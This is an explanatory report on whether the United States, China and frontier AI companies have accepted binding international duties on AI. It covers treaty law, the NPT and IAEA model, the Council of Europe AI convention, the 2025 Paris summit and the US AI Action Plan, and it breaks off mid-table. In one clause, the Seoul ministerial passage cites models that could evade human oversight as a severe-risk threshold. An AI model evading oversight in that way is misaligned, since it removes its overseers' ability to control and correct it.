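# What the United States, China and Frontier AI Companies Have Said About Accepting Binding International Duties

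## What makes an international duty binding, and on whom

Since 2023, efforts to agree on international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) have produced summit declarations, company pledges and United Nations resolutions, but as of December 2026 no treaty limits how capable an AI system a state or company may build. Proposals for such a treaty usually rest on a reciprocal duty, in which the leading states accept limits on themselves in exchange for other states holding back too. These proposals therefore depend on the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models, and on the companies themselves. These frontier companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China.

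Officials of both governments and executives of several companies have at times spoken in favour of international rules. Any resulting obligation on them would depend on the legal form of what they said or signed, and on who was to bear the duty.

### From a speech to a treaty

A duty is binding when breaking it is a legal wrong under international or national law. A speech does not normally create such a duty, though in narrow circumstances a state can bind itself by what it says publicly. In 1974 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled that France was legally bound by its public statements that it would end nuclear tests in the atmosphere, because France had meant to commit itself. A minister's statement that the world needs rules for AI does not commit the state in this way.

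A declaration is a text that several governments endorse together, often at the end of a summit. American lawyers class most declarations as non-binding instruments. Mulligan (2023) writes in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for the US Congress, that such instruments do not change existing law but can carry moral and political weight. One example is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 countries made promises on borders and human rights. Governments sign declarations as well as treaties, so a signature alone is little evidence that a text is binding.

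A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or state that creates no legal obligation. A company that breaks one may lose trust, and it may face a legal claim if it misled customers or investors, but the promise itself gives nobody a legal right to enforce it.

A domestic statute binds every company it covers, whether or not the company agreed to it, and regulators and courts enforce it. But it creates no duty towards other countries. A state that regulates its own AI developers can repeal the statute the following year without giving any foreign government grounds for a legal complaint.

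A treaty does allow other governments to make that complaint. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A "framework" or a "memorandum" can therefore be a treaty if the parties meant it to be one. According to Mulligan, American officials presume that an agreement is binding unless its text or clear evidence from the negotiations indicates otherwise. They also consider how formal and specific it is.

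### Signature and ratification

Signing a treaty does not usually make a state a party to it. Most modern treaties also require ratification, by which the state formally confirms that it accepts the text. Between signing and ratifying, the state has only a weak duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention. Kritsiotis's *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose* quotes the rule that the state must "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. It is hard to say which acts those are, and Gragl and Fitzmaurice's *Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention* counts the article among the most opaque in the convention because it leaves open when a state has breached it and what follows from a breach.

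The gap between signing a treaty and ratifying it can last for decades. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, and neither country has ratified it.

In the United States, the president negotiates treaties but can ratify them only after two-thirds of the Senate consents. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a contested treaty needs votes from both. The Senate can also attach reservations and other conditions, which the president must accept to ratify the treaty.

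Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90% of American international agreements are executive agreements, which the president concludes without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. Some rest on ordinary legislation passed by both houses, some on an earlier treaty, and some only on the president's own constitutional powers. All of them bind the United States under international law, but they can be short-lived. Barack Obama brought the United States into the Paris Agreement on climate change by executive agreement, and his successor withdrew.

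An AI agreement could set off a dispute over how the United States should approve it. Presidents have traditionally submitted arms control agreements to the Senate as treaties. When it consented to several of these, the Senate declared that it would consider agreements limiting American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only as treaties. But a 1961 statute lets Congress approve such limits by ordinary legislation, as it did in 1972 for an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons. A cap on training commercial models is not clearly arms control, though one that covered military AI might well be.

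China's constitution gives the decision on important treaties to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of some 170 legislators that sits between the full congress's annual sessions. The president ratifies treaties in accordance with its decisions, and the State Council, China's cabinet, can approve lesser agreements on its own. The Communist Party's leadership controls all of these bodies, so none of them is an independent hurdle to ratification in the way the US Senate is. A Chinese signature should therefore be a better guide to ratification than an American one, but it isn't fully reliable, since China has signed the nuclear test-ban treaty without ratifying it.

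### How a treaty reaches a company

The Vienna Convention applies "to treaties between States", which companies cannot join. International law does bind private individuals in some fields, such as war crimes, but no such rule covers AI development. A company that signs an international text alongside governments is still making a voluntary commitment.

A treaty limit on AI would bind a company in two steps. A state would first accept the duty, then turn it into a rule that its own regulators and courts can apply. In the United States, the second step often requires Congress. American courts apply a treaty provision directly only if it is "self-executing", meaning that it works as law without further legislation. According to *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, a guide from the American Society of International Law, any other provision takes effect in the courts only through an implementing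 act. The United States owes the duty to its treaty partners even before Congress passes that act. Congress can also override a treaty in domestic law with a later statute, but this leaves the country in breach of the treaty.

In the nuclear industry, international duties reach operators through domestic law. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Treaties and Conventions* describes how selected American facilities report their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and admit its inspectors on request. The government made the promise to the IAEA, and the operators comply because American rules require them to. Like those operators, an AI company that says it would welcome international oversight cannot take on a treaty duty alone, so the best evidence of its attitude is how it behaves when a legislature or regulator proposes to bind it.

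### The unequal duties of the NPT

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), a familiar model for AI proposals, gives different duties to different members. The treaty text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Liou counts 186 other parties, all non-nuclear-weapon states, in the IAEA explainer *Legally bound*.

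The 186 non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III obliges them to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use on their territory or under their control. They must declare this material to the agency, which inspects it to check that none goes into weapons. In exchange, they get their neighbours' restraint, a recognised right to nuclear energy, and a promise in Article IV that all parties will facilitate the exchange of equipment and knowledge.

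The five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise in Article I not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state make them. This duty is binding, but it suits states that wanted to keep the weapons to themselves. The treaty's only operative duty on their existing arsenals is Article VI, which obliges every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. It sets no warhead limits or deadline and requires no inspections. Lawyers still dispute what it requires, and *The Meaning of Article VI*, a study of the clause, starts from the premise that its exact scope is uncertain. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said the duty includes concluding the negotiations, but in an advisory opinion, which does not bind states. All five states still have nuclear weapons 58 years after the treaty opened for signature.

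The NPT also does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to admit inspectors. Each has nonetheless concluded a voluntary offer agreement, under which it lists facilities and the IAEA may choose which of them to inspect. *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, from Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, attributes these agreements to non-nuclear states' concern that inspections would put their own nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The agreements are voluntary in that each state decides whether to enter one and which sites to offer, but they are binding once in force. The US Senate consented unanimously to the American agreement in 1980.

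The resulting inspection is limited. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, the United States and Britain list all their civilian facilities as eligible, though Britain excludes some for national security. Yet the IAEA's report for 2019, as summarised by Hiroshima for Peace, listed only one storage facility in the United States and three sites in China: a power reactor, a research reactor and an enrichment plant. The agency has some reason to send its inspectors elsewhere, since states that openly have nuclear weapons have no secret bomb programme to uncover.

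Pressure from non-nuclear states has slightly narrowed the gap between their inspection duties and those of the nuclear states. In the 1990s the IAEA drew up a stricter model agreement, the additional protocol, and the United States was its strongest proponent. According to the State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* analysis, many non-nuclear states urged the United States to accept the same provisions voluntarily. It agreed, signing its protocol in 1998 and bringing it into force in 2009. All five nuclear states now have one, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group.

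The NPT's 186 non-nuclear-weapon states cannot tighten the duties of the five nuclear-weapon states by themselves, because any amendment needs the votes of all five. They can raise the issue at a review conference every five years, but it works by consensus. The latest, which closed in May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a major obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the American delegation insisted on keeping and Iran refused to accept. The treaty remains in force. The United States and China are both among the five, whose duties are lighter, so if either called for an "NPT for AI", it could mean a treaty whose heaviest duties fall on everyone else.

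### What the IAEA can and cannot do

The IAEA, which OpenAI's leaders took in 2023 as a model for a body to oversee superintelligence, draws its powers from its Statute, the NPT and its agreements with individual states. In 2024 its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities. The Statute, as printed in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), provides for access "at all times to all places and data", but only for items under safeguards, and in practice each state's agreement sets the terms. An additional protocol gives inspectors short-notice access to any building on a nuclear site and lets them take environmental samples; by the IAEA's count, 144 states had one in force in June 2025. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, as the Department of Energy's *The Safeguards System of the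 International Atomic Energy Agency* (2021) explains. The five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT each hold a veto there. The agency cannot force its way into a site or keep a state in the NPT, which any party may leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Iran's current dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shows that a legal duty can remain in force after inspections stop at some sites. Iran has kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025. The agency therefore cannot verify what became of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and should be checked every month under the agency's guidelines. In November 2026, Iran replied that it could not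 discuss monitoring under the threat of further attack, but reaffirmed its commitment to its safeguards duties (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). Western governments blame Iranian "stonewalling" and point out that the agency sees no technical obstacle to a return (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

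### Four tests

Four questions sort the statements that governments and companies make about international limits on AI.

1. Is the duty legally binding? A statute or a treaty in force passes. A declaration or a company pledge fails, however many people signed it, and a treaty that a state has signed but not ratified carries little more than the interim duty of Article 18.

2. Does it fall on the speaker? In September 2025 the United States told the IAEA's board that Iran "does not get to pick and choose" when to carry out its "legally binding safeguards obligations", a statement that Iran Watch's *U.S. Statement* (2025) reproduces. The duty was real, but it was Iran's. The United States itself chooses which of its facilities to offer for inspection.

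3. Can outsiders check it? Article III of the NPT comes with inspectors and Article VI does not. For limits on AI, the methods of checking are far less settled than nuclear accounting.

4. Has the speaker signed it, voted for it or obeyed it? These acts can come apart. A vote for a UN General Assembly resolution usually supports a recommendation, which binds nobody. Conversely, the United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, yet Mulligan notes that its courts and executive branch generally treat the convention as a statement of customary law on many matters.

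## The Council of Europe AI convention that the United States signed in 2024

The United States has signed one treaty written specifically for AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Richard Verma, a deputy secretary of state, signed it in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, as the U.S. State Department (2024) announced that day. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, ran the negotiations. The convention will bind the countries that ratify it, and the United States has not ratified it. American negotiators agreed to sign only on the condition that each government could decide how far the treaty's rules would apply to private companies.

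### How the United States came to sign

The Council of Europe set up a committee in 2022 to draft a binding treaty on AI. Eleven states from outside the organisation, including the United States, took part as non-voting observers. Even so, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws heavily on interviews, found that the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks.

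By Hoxtell's account, the Biden administration took part because it wanted democracies to agree on how governments should and should not use AI, and because it thought such an agreement would help in the rivalry with China. But it had little domestic law to build on. Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI, and the president could act only within existing statutes, which in practice meant giving orders to federal agencies. American officials therefore pushed for broad principles and for a treaty about governments' own use of AI.

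The State Department described the result in the same terms when Verma signed, calling it a shared baseline for "rights-respecting AI activities by governments".

### What the treaty requires

Most of the duties apply existing human rights law. Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), Article 4 obliges each party to keep AI activities consistent with its human rights obligations. Article 5 requires measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and judicial independence. It also requires measures to protect elections and public debate.

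Other articles set out principles such as transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability. If an AI system may significantly affect people's human rights, they must be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to contest the system's decisions. Article 16 requires governments to have measures for assessing and reducing risks, including testing systems before their first use "where appropriate". The treaty itself does not ban any uses of AI, but each party must consider whether to ban or suspend those it judges incompatible with human rights.

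These duties give governments wide discretion. They usually require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that considers its current law adequate does not have to change it. The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report on the treaty confirms this, and adds that non-binding guidance can count as a measure and that no provision is meant to create new human rights obligations. The report is good evidence of what the drafters intended, though it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

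Three areas are wholly or partly outside the treaty:

- National defence is excluded altogether.
- A party need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests, although the text records an understanding that such activities will respect international law and democratic institutions.
- Research and development on systems "not yet made available for use" is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

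The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security. According to Hoxtell's interviewees, it argued that a treaty covering security agencies would keep out countries such as China unless they accepted limits on their own agencies. The European Commission had no mandate from EU member states to agree, because they had just insisted on removing national security from the EU's AI Act, and the United States gave way. The treaty would probably have excluded military AI anyway, because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes defence from its work.

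### The dispute over private companies

Negotiators argued longest over whether the treaty should cover companies that were not working for a government. The European Commission wanted to cover them by default and let individual states opt out. The United States, backed by Britain, Canada and Japan, wanted to leave them out unless a state opted in. The disagreement stalled the talks in January 2024. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States and its allies, including Israel, threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies.

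According to Hoxtell, the American reason was legal and political. The administration could accept duties on federal agencies and their contractors because Congress had already given it authority over them. It had no comparable authority over the rest of the industry, and did not want a treaty to go further than Congress had. This is a serious argument, since a government that signs a duty it cannot carry out at home risks breaching it. But it does not fully explain the American position, because the United States could have signed a stronger text and asked Congress for the legislation before ratifying, as is common with treaties.

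European governments were less committed to having the treaty cover companies than the Commission's stance implied. Germany, France, Spain and several others put wide participation ahead of strict rules, and the AI Act would regulate companies in the EU regardless of the treaty.

The compromise is in Article 3. Each party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to "private actors acting on their behalf". For all other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by "taking other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time.

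Hoxtell treats this as a victory for the American opt-in, which is true only of the detailed rules. Governments can choose whether to apply those rules to companies, but every party has a binding duty to address private-sector risks. The explanatory report says this duty "does not necessarily require additional legislation" and that voluntary measures are acceptable, so a ratifying government could point to pledges its companies had already made.

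Companies said little. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the firms and industry bodies that attended, but according to Hoxtell they realised early that the treaty would place no new duties directly on them. Industry attendance fell considerably after the committee published a working draft in July 2023.

Others objected strongly. In an open letter reproduced in *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, a coalition urged negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject a blanket exemption for national security. Campaigners feared that unequal coverage and the exemption would together leave people with "little meaningful protection", according to a letter quoted in the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*. They had limited means of pressing the point because governments had excluded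 them from the drafting group. The CAIDP, an American research and advocacy group on AI policy, blamed the exclusion on the states that were not Council of Europe members. Officials told Hoxtell that the closed group was meant to speed up the work and stop leaks.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, publicly criticised the draft despite having a seat in the EU delegation. In a statement issued as the final negotiating session opened on 11 March 2024, the EDPS (2024) called the text a potential "missed opportunity". It said the provisions were so general and declaratory that countries would inevitably apply them differently, and it regretted the absence of "red lines" prohibiting the most dangerous uses. It also argued that limiting the treaty to public bodies would contradict the committee's instructions, which called for a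 cross-sector instrument. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) welcomed the finished draft that April but unanimously described the separate treatment of companies as "a significant loophole". It urged member states to apply the treaty to companies in full when they ratified it.

### Status in late 2026

The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Albania became the twenty-first signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three required from member states. The European Parliament had approved the convention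 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Governments have made different choices under Article 3 in their declarations so far. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The United States made no declaration when it signed, and would have to make one only if it ratifies the treaty.

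The convention met opposition in Washington before Joe Biden left office. In a letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, complained that the administration was coordinating AI policy with Britain and the EU although it had "no such explicit direction from Congress", and cited the convention as an example.

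The Trump administration appears to have said nothing in public about the convention. It has not ratified the treaty or, so far as the Dutch register shows, withdrawn the American signature. In January 2026 Donald Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The list includes the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, but not the AI convention. This omission is weak evidence of support, because the review behind the memorandum examined treaties to which the United States "is a party", and it is not a party to this one. Hoxtell judged American ratification under Trump "highly unlikely", and the administration's turn against international AI rules in 2025 also suggests that it is unlikely.

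If a later president sought the Senate's consent, senators would have less room than usual to attach conditions. The treaty allows only one reservation, which lets federal states adjust their obligations to the division of powers between central and state governments. However, any party can withdraw on three months' notice without giving a reason.

China is not a signatory and cannot become one. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the outside states that took part in the negotiations may sign, and China did not take part. Once the treaty is in force, China could join by accession, but only if the existing parties unanimously agreed to invite it. The Council of Europe (2024) announced that countries "from all over the world" would be eligible, but they are eligible only on these terms. Any party could therefore block China's accession, including the United States if it ratified. China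 would also have to accept duties on judicial independence and free public debate that its political system does not meet.

### The non-binding texts of the same period

The Biden administration put more diplomatic effort into texts that created no legal duties. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and it published a revised version that November. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, though not China. Endorsing states promise to review the legality of their military AI, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and be able to shut down systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration covers their own armed forces, which the Council of Europe convention leaves out, but it is expressly not legally binding and sets up no inspections. The first version also called for human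 control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version dropped this.

The United States also sponsored the UN General Assembly's first general resolution on AI, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. The resolution calls on all states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, and encourages them to develop safeguards and help poorer countries get access to AI. It applies only to non-military AI, and because it is a recommendation, it does not bind China or the United States.

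### What it would mean for a frontier company

The convention is stronger in legal form than either of these texts. But even if the United States ratified it and it came into force, it would have little effect on a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

| Company's activity | Duty on the US government after ratification |
|---|---|
| Training and testing a model before release | None, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
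| Selling a model to the public or to businesses | Address the risks, possibly through voluntary measures alone |
| Running a system for a civilian agency, such as one that assesses benefit claims | Apply the treaty in full |
| Supplying an intelligence agency for national security work | None under this treaty |
| Supplying the armed forces | None under this treaty |

Companies would probably notice the treaty's effects only in their work for civilian agencies, through procurement rules and contract terms. The treaty does not limit the computing power used in training or the capabilities of a model. Its research exemption covers much of the period in which a developer decides how powerful a system to build. The treaty also does not say whether a model that a company uses only internally counts as "made available for use".

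The treaty binds states that ratify it, which the United States has not yet done. Its duties fall on governments, and the American government negotiated mainly for duties on itself and its contractors. The treaty provides for little outside checking. Each party reports to a conference of the parties within two years and periodically after that, and sets up its own independent oversight body. The parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and no international inspector can visit a company. As a signatory, the United States has only a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose until it ratifies or renounces the treaty. The treaty's obligations are so general that it is hard to think of an AI policy that would clearly breach that duty.

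## The United States at the 2025 Paris summit and in the AI Action Plan

The American approach to international texts on AI changed under Donald Trump, who took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's main executive order on AI the same day. Three weeks later, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, about 60 governments, including China's, endorsed a declaration on AI, but the United States and Britain declined. The declaration was not binding, so endorsing it would not have placed the United States under any legal duty. In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, whose international section calls for a good deal from other countries and very little from the United States.

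### The Paris declaration

France hosted the summit with India as co-chair. The declaration's full title is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Its signatories set broad priorities: wider access to AI, safe and trustworthy systems, less concentrated markets, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability and closer cooperation on governance. They also called for "a global reflection", as Computer Weekly quotes it, on subjects including safety, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. They did not promise to limit any kind of AI system or to let anyone inspect one.

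The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) classifies the statement as a non-binding instrument ("NBI") and records that all member states' delegations voted on 6 February for the EU to endorse it. Governments therefore had a text to consider several days before the summit opened. The Law Gazette counts 60 national signatories, plus the EU and the African Union.

### What Washington had signed before

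The United States had endorsed the main texts of both earlier AI summits. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on such risks. They also agreed that their policies might differ with national circumstances and that developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

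Governments issued two texts at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces both in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration supporting cooperation between national AI safety institutes. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement. The United States joined both texts and China joined neither, although a Chinese delegation attended the ministerial session, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Companies made separate promises in Seoul.

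The ministers' statement came closest to placing a duty on a frontier state. Ministers recognised "our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from publicly or commercially available frontier models in their own jurisdictions. They also planned to identify thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples were models that could meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris declaration contained no thresholds.

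| Text | United States | China | What governments said they would do about frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Build a shared understanding of the risks and develop national policies |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Support safety institutes and cooperation between them |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Endorsed | Attended but did not endorse | Set up national frameworks and identify thresholds for severe risk |
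| Paris declaration, February 2025 | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Cooperate on safety in general terms, without thresholds |

The United States had accepted a text in Seoul that was more demanding on dangerous capabilities than the declaration it refused in Paris. The new administration's politics and the declaration's wording are therefore likelier reasons for the refusal than how much the declaration required.

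### Vance's argument

The American government did not explain its decision, according to the Law Gazette. The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025) mentions reports that American officials had questioned the wording, which reportedly referred to sustainable and inclusive AI. The fullest public evidence of the administration's thinking is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit on 11 February, in which he did not mention the declaration.

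Vance made four main points, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025): that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs for American workers. The point about regulation matters most for international limits.

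Vance began by arguing that AI could bring gains in medicine, security and the economy on the scale of those from the steam engine, but that they will not arrive if rules deter people from taking risks. He said "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

He then said that the loudest calls for regulation often come from companies that already lead the market, so governments should ask whether a safety rule would serve the public or the incumbent. This suspicion is reasonable because a large company can absorb compliance costs that would bankrupt a start-up. It applies less to a limit on training frontier models, which would affect the few companies able to train them but not most start-ups.

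Vance was more specific about foreign rules. He said American companies already had to deal with the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online content, and small firms faced endless legal costs under its privacy law, the GDPR. Some, he said, had blocked European users to avoid this. He said he had heard that foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and declared that "America cannot and will not accept that". He was objecting to binding duties, but ones that foreign governments impose through their own statutes on companies that do business in their countries. He did not name the EU's AI Act, although its first bans had taken effect nine days earlier.

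Vance did not reject every international regime. He said that America did not want to "go it alone" and that building trust would require "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it. He added that safety concerns had not gone "out the window". He did not describe the regimes he had in mind. His words would fit common technical standards or an agreement between governments to regulate each other's companies lightly, but on any ordinary reading they would not fit a cap on AI capabilities.

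Vance also accused authoritarian governments of stealing AI and using it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and promised to block them. He warned other countries that buying cheap technology from such governments meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". His examples, CCTV cameras and 5G equipment, almost certainly referred to China, though he did not name it.

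Near the end of his speech, Vance described holding the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said weapons like it are dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty in the right ones. He warned countries that share this inheritance that choosing "to hold ourselves back" on AI would put its future at risk.

That argument is about restraint by one side. Vance did not discuss a reciprocal duty, which would also restrain the rival. If AI is as beneficial as he claimed, a joint limit would still delay the benefits for everybody. But the worry about losing a lead to an authoritarian state would then depend on whether each side could check that the other was complying. A defender of Vance could fairly reply that nobody in Paris had offered him such a deal.

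### Reactions to the speech

American advocates of light regulation welcomed Vance's speech. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praised it as a rejection of "European-style, risk-averse" regulation. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift" after two summits focused on safety. *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI* (2025), an editorial from the government's broadcaster, VOA, repeated Vance's warning about overregulation.

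Adamson and Madhani reported in *Vance rails against excessive regulation at Paris AI summit* that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted the next one to focus on the risks of AI, economic disruption and the need for democracies to keep the lead. Vance also wanted democracies to keep the lead. Amodei runs the kind of leading company whose motives Vance questioned, but that alone does not make Amodei wrong about the risks.

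The Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, also thought the summit had fallen short, but they welcomed the declaration's move away from the "AI safety" emphasis of earlier meetings. Disappointment with Paris therefore did not always reflect a wish for limits on frontier models. President Emmanuel Macron, the host, partly shared Vance's position. According to DW, he called for less red tape at the summit while pressing for "trustworthy AI".

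### Britain's different reason

Britain also refused to sign the declaration, but for different reasons. A government spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said Britain agreed with much of the declaration but thought it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity.

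Many observers suspected that the British government was following the United States. A spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer denied it, telling reporters, "This is not about the U.S." (Associated Press, carried by Newsday, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, told the BBC that it was difficult to see what the government disagreed with in the statement.

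Five months later, Twycross (2025), a minister replying to a question from the House of Lords, gave the same official reason in almost identical words. The government also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute soon after the summit, which fits its stress on security and a wish to please Washington equally well. If both are taken at face value, Britain objected that the text was too vague, while Vance warned in his speech against too much regulation. The British statement does not show that Britain would have accepted a binding text if France had offered one.

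### International bodies in the AI Action Plan

Trump ordered an AI action plan in January 2025, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July. It consists mostly of recommendations to federal agencies and is not law. The third of its three pillars covers diplomacy and security.

The AI Action Plan has a passage headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", which names the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the International Telecommunication Union and ICANN, which manages internet addresses. The White House supports cooperation among "like-minded nations" but argues that too many of these bodies' efforts have promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct whose cultural aims conflict with American values. It also complains that Chinese companies have swayed some of this work to shape technical standards for surveillance and facial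 recognition.

The heading covers only the last of these complaints. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so Chinese influence is a poor explanation for objections to their work. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* likewise concludes that the regulations and codes annoyed the administration more than China did. The White House does not name the codes it dislikes. The best-known candidate is the G7's voluntary Hiroshima Process code for developers of advanced AI, which the United States had promised to support when it signed the Seoul Declaration 14 months earlier.

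Even so, the plan does not recommend leaving any of these bodies. The State and Commerce departments are to use the American position in them to "vigorously advocate" approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. This is close to Vance's view in Paris that international rules are acceptable if they help the industry. The passage does not mention any limit that the United States itself might accept.

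### Exports and controls

The AI Action Plan proposes that the United States export its "full AI technology stack", from chips and models to finished applications and technical standards, to any country that joins what the White House calls "America's AI alliance". Groups of companies would propose packages, the Commerce Department would select some, and bodies such as the Export-Import Bank would help arrange the deals. Buyers would have to meet security requirements approved by the US government. The reasoning is that countries that cannot buy American AI will buy from rivals and come to depend on them.

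The plan proposes no founding treaty for its "alliance" and no guarantee of supply, although the word suggests mutual obligations like those in NATO. A customer government would have to rely on its contracts and its trust in American policy.

Export controls are the other half of the strategy. The White House wants to deny advanced AI chips to "foreign adversaries" and recommends three main steps:

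- exploring features that reveal where a chip is, so that officials can check that it has not reached a "country of concern";
- monitoring how buyers use chips in countries where the risk of diversion is high;
- controlling the component sub-systems of chip-making machines, as well as the major systems already covered.

The first two are verification methods, and a treaty limiting AI training might well use similar ones to find out who has how many chips. Under the plan, American officials would check other countries.

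The AI Action Plan makes its most explicit demand of allies, who should "follow U.S. controls, and not backfill" by selling adversaries what American companies may not. If allies do backfill, the plan says the United States should use secondary tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export licensing to goods made abroad with American technology. The White House wants agreements that cover existing American controls and "all future controls", so allies would be agreeing to rules that Washington has not yet written. It prefers to negotiate these agreements among small groups of countries, "avoiding the sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies", though the word "sole" leaves room for treaties as one route among several.

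### Who bears the duties

| Measure in the plan | Who would bear a duty | What the United States would owe other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack exports | Buyers, who must meet American security requirements | Nothing beyond individual contracts |
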